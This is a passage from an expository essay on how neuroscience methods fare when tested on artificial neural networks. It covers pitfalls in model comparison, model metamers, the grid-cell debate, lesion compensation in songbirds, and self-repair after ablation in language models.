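This objection is reasonable, and it supports the proposal in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* to try the methods on trained networks instead. Results there have been mixed. Hu and colleagues cite language models that encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require, so an analysis can find information that the network never uses. They also cite experiments by David Bau and others in which changing the activity of interpretable units changed the network's behavior. The methods seem to work better on trained networks than on the chip, but a researcher still has to check each result by intervening on the network.

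### A good fit to the wrong model

Researchers often rank models of the visual cortex by how well they predict neural recordings. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested whether such a ranking would find the right model if that model were among the candidates.

The first test compared networks of very different designs with recordings from monkeys. In three of four visual areas, the networks' scores were close, with a standard deviation below 0.03. In the fourth, V1, networks with built-in properties of real V1 neurons did clearly better. The close scores could mean that the designs are equally good models, or that the scoring method can't distinguish better models from worse ones.

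Han and colleagues used an artificial network, the target, in place of a brain and sampled 3,000 units from each of its layers. They compared the target with six candidate networks. One candidate had the same design as the target, but in nearly every case its training had started from different random weights. This was an easier test than a real brain would be, because the target had no noise and the right design was always among the candidates.

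The study used two common scores to compare the candidate network with the target network. Linear regression predicts the activity of each target unit from a weighted sum of the candidate's units. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely the two networks agree on which images are similar.

Regression identified the right design for most layers, but for several layers of three targets, a wrong design scored higher. One of these targets was ResNet18. It has no recurrent connections (loops that feed activity back), but some of its layers most resembled CORnet-S, which does. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might conclude that the brain area relies on feedback. CKA identified the right design for every target tested, though some wrong designs came close.

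Han and colleagues also tested whether the scores could reveal a general design principle. They compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 that use attention, which lets each part of an image draw on any other. Each of three targets used either convolution or attention, but no candidate had exactly the target's design. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly for 15 of the target layers with CKA and 10 with regression.

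Encouragingly, the scores identified designs better in deeper layers and with more natural images, and CKA did better when it included every unit. But AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. The regression score may therefore be close to its ceiling, which would make further improvements hard to interpret.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, suggest why regression can favour the wrong model. A network with more varied activity gives the regression more patterns to mix, so it may fit almost any recording better. They measure this variety as the effective dimensionality

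D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance of one independent pattern of activity. Four equally strong patterns give D = 4, while four with variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give D = 1.6. In data on navigation in mice, vision in macaques and hearing in humans, prediction scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of D. This is only a correlation, so networks with more varied activity could also be better models.

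A direct test is to find a stimulus for which two models make different predictions. For example, Han and colleagues suggest changing two distant parts of an image and checking whether the effects on a response interact. They could interact in a densely connected network but may not in one with only local connections. Han and colleagues also recommend checking anatomy separately, because a model that needs connections the brain lacks is wrong however well it predicts responses.

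### Images that the network cannot tell apart

To recognise a face or a word, a system has to ignore some differences, such as the lighting or the speaker's voice. A network may not ignore the same differences as an animal. In the invented corner circuit, V, H and C are all silent for both a completely dark patch and a completely bright one, so their outputs don't distinguish the two.

Stimuli that differ physically but produce the same response in a system are called metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created them as follows:

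1. They showed a network a natural image and recorded its activity at one stage.
2. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until they produced almost the same activity at that stage.
3. They checked that the match was much closer than for random pairs of images, and that the network still put the new image in the same category.
4. They asked people to choose which of 16 categories the image belonged to.

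They tested ten vision networks this way. Images matched at an early stage usually looked like the original. People did little better than guessing on images matched at the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. Three of the first five networks had ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting brain recordings. Late-stage matches were also hard to recognise for networks trained without labelled examples and for two speech-recognition networks, where people tried to identify the words in the matched sounds.

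A model of object recognition arguably should not have to reproduce every way people can tell two images apart, so Feather and colleagues asked only whether people recognised the object or word. Changes to the networks' design or training made the metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural images or sounds.

People were better at recognising a network's metamers when other networks also recognised them. This suggests that unrecognisable metamers come mostly from quirks of individual networks, not from the task the networks share. A researcher can therefore easily screen a stand-in network by showing its metamers to other networks before experimenting on an animal.

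A model can pass this test without being right. One that copied every pixel would pass, because its only metamer for an image is the image itself. Feather and colleagues also tested people's judgements rather than neurons. With a digital twin, researchers can test neurons directly by showing an animal different images that the twin predicts will produce the same response, much as the mouse study did with its 20 varied images per neuron. *MAME* describes a related method that uses feedback from people to guide the search for metamers.

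### When the modeller's choices produce the match

Grid cells, which have hexagonal firing patterns, are thought to help with path integration, or tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Several groups trained networks on this task and reported that grid-like units appeared. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues found hexagonal grid cells in networks whose activity could not fall below zero (*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*). If the task alone produced grid cells, that would be strong evidence that similar tasks lead brains and networks to similar solutions.

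In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to test whether learning to track position produces grid cells. A network counted as having learned the task if it could track its position in a 2.2-metre-square arena to within 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal patterns. Most learned the task, but few had such a unit.

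The result depended on how the network had to report its position. Lattices did not appear when the targets were coordinates, or simple bumps of activity centred on different places. They did appear when each target was a narrow bump minus a wider one, but only for particular versions of this shape. The subtraction builds a spacing into the target. Suppose the two bumps have equal volume and widths σ and 2σ. The target then contains waves of different lengths, and the strength of a wave that repeats every 2π/k is

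e^(−k²σ²/2) − e^(−2k²σ²).

This is zero at k = 0, peaks near k = 0.96/σ, and shrinks at larger k. The strongest wave therefore repeats every 6.5σ, or 78 cm if σ is 12 cm. In the trained networks, wider bumps did produce wider grid spacing. Each network also had only one spacing, whereas a real animal has several groups of grid cells with different spacings.

If the bumps instead have equal heights, the longest waves are the strongest and no intermediate spacing stands out. Schaeffer and colleagues found that earlier papers described bumps of equal height, but their code used bumps of equal volume. They also varied the relative heights of the bumps within the range that theory favoured. Only one of 1,086 runs did as well as the version in the code, and two repeats of that run with different random starting weights did not.

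Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that grid cells appear exactly when their theory predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that the theory is about the training target, not path integration, because networks given no information about movement can also develop grid-like units when trained on that target. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues concluded in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

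In *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (2026), Dorrell and Whittington, who also have their own theory of grid cells, agree with parts of both positions. They think the brain could simply use the right settings, so the sensitivity to settings isn't fatal. They see a more serious problem in the targets, which are meant to represent place cells, the cells that fire when an animal is in a particular place. The firing patterns of real place cells don't have the required shape.

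However, path integration does affect how the grids line up. Without it, models with this target produce two groups of grids, rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other. Adding it aligns the grids, as in real animals. To produce several spacings as well, a model needs a training goal that stops rewarding it for separating places it already distinguishes well. The original claim that path integration was enough was therefore too strong.

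Units in a network that resemble grid cells may do a different job. Dorrell and Whittington report that in standard recurrent networks, units with striped patterns do the path integration, and the networks can still do it without the grid-like units. In mice, by contrast, a genetic change that disrupted grid cells but spared other spatial cells impaired path integration. Silencing a network's grid-like units to see whether path integration gets worse is therefore a useful check before treating them as a model of grid cells.

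Researchers can test whether a match was built in by varying design choices unrelated to the task and reporting how often the match appears across all training runs. They can also look for matches in properties that nobody used to design the network, such as the retina network's match to interneurons. Schaeffer and colleagues think it highly improbable that these networks would have led anyone to predict grid cells if biologists had not already discovered them.

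### When the rest of the system reacts

Silencing a part can make it seem more or less important than it is. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) investigated why zebra finches lose their song when researchers briefly silence a region called Nif, but recover it after Nif is destroyed. Nif excites HVC, a region thought to set the song's timing.

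In five birds, a drug that silenced Nif made the song sound like the babbling of young birds. Injecting the drug 0.3 to 0.5 mm higher, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the babbling was probably not caused by the drug spreading to HVC. Five other birds did not sing for two days after their Nif was destroyed, then sang almost normally, so practice cannot explain their recovery.

To see what happened in the meantime, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. This succeeded in four of 11 birds. HVC's background activity dropped at once and then recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours, the time it took to regain 63% of the loss. The song was back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during singing by the third. In a simulation, HVC could recover if its neurons adjusted their own excitability.

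The likely explanation is that silencing Nif suddenly deprives HVC of excitation, so HVC can't function normally until it adjusts. A researcher who only silenced Nif might have concluded that it stores part of the song. Rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 ms apart, showed a similar pattern. A drug in the motor cortex disrupted one rat's timing, but when researchers later destroyed the area and tested the rat ten days afterwards, its skill was unaffected.

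Permanent damage can mislead in the opposite direction. *Methods matter* gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, two brain regions that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Destroying either one causes only a temporary problem, but destroying both causes a lasting one. Someone who destroyed one region at a time and tested the animals after they had recovered might conclude that neither region matters.

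Normal behaviour after damage doesn't mean the original mechanism has returned. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes finches whose song recovered after researchers blocked inhibitory neurons in HVC, although HVC neurons' activity returned only partly to normal.

Compensation in language models is faster. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have taught the models to cope with losses.

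Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads. They calculated how much one head directly contributed to the score that a model gives the correct next word. If the head adds 0.5 to the score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair in models of many sizes, but the amount varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the score even rose after the ablation.

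Self-repair happens without any change in the weights, and some of it is a side effect of the model's arithmetic. Before computing the scores, the model divides its activity by roughly the activity's overall size. Suppose the activity has a strength of 6 in the direction of the correct word, with 3 of that coming from one head, and a strength of 8 in an unrelated direction. The size is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so the strength toward the correct word after division is 6/10 = 0.60. Without the head, the size falls to √(3² + 8²) = 8.54, and the strength after division is 3/8.54 = 0.35, instead of the 0.30 it would be if the model still divided by 10. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

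In another mechanism, a later part of the network normally cancels some of what the head adds. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

Silencing Nif in finches exaggerated its role in song, while ablating a head in a language model often hides part of what it does, so the two results need opposite corrections. Rushing and Nanda think many circuit analyses are still sound despite this problem, because they only need to separate important parts from unimportant ones, and a few parts usually matter far more than the rest. Borderline parts may still be misclassified.

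To reduce these errors in a language model, researchers can replace a head's output with its output for an unrelated text, which usually disturbs the rest of the network less than setting it to zero. They can also hold the rescaling fixed. In an animal, they can record downstream regions during the silencing and compare brief silencing with permanent damage.

To find backups, researchers can remove parts in groups. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted text, disables four, six or all eight attention heads in a layer by making them spread their attention evenly. In the experiments on mice preparing a movement, silencing both halves of the motor area prevented the recovery that occurred when only one half was silenced.

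### Five questions for a claimed explanation

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for judging explanations of brains and artificial networks. They also warn that every result depends partly on how it was measured. For example, when researchers replace activity inside a language model, the results can depend on how they corrupt the input.

In a hypothetical experiment, mice run for shelter when a dark disc overhead expands like an approaching hawk. Researchers fit a digital twin to part of the visual cortex and find a group of neurons, L, that respond more strongly the faster the disc expands. When they silence L in living mice, the mice flee in 30% of trials instead of 80%. The researchers claim that L triggers escape by measuring the speed of expansion.

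| Question | Check on the claim about L |
|---|---|
| Are these neurons the right thing to study? | Leave L out of the recordings and try to read the speed from the other neurons. |
| Does the animal use the information? | Show the same disc many times and see whether L's activity predicts when the mouse flees. |
| What do the neurons contribute? | Find out whether L measures speed or only keeps a later region excitable. |
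| How do the parts work together? | Silence L and another visual pathway, separately and together. |
| What stays the same elsewhere? | Repeat the work with new mice, other discs and twins trained from different starting weights. |

In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read information about a task from the remaining neurons after leaving out those individually selective for it. In human vision, they can read an object's category from activity in many areas, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

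To answer the third question, the researchers could silence L and give the later region steady stimulation instead. If L only keeps that region excitable, the mice should again flee from fast discs and ignore slow ones. If L supplies the measurement of speed, steady stimulation might make the mice flee more often, but it should not restore the difference in how they respond to fast and slow discs.

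The fourth question matters because the silenced mice still fled in 30% of trials. Suppose silencing the other pathway alone changes nothing, but silencing both reduces escapes to 5%. The other pathway would then be a partial backup for L, and the claim would have to include it.

Depending on the answer to the fifth question, the researchers may need to revisit the first. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same kind of activity learned different individual features, but each autoencoder's features together covered much the same set of directions. If analyzing different twins likewise led the researchers to different neurons but the same pattern across the population, their claim should be about the pattern. Until they have made these checks, their silencing result supports only the claim that mice flee less often when L is silent.
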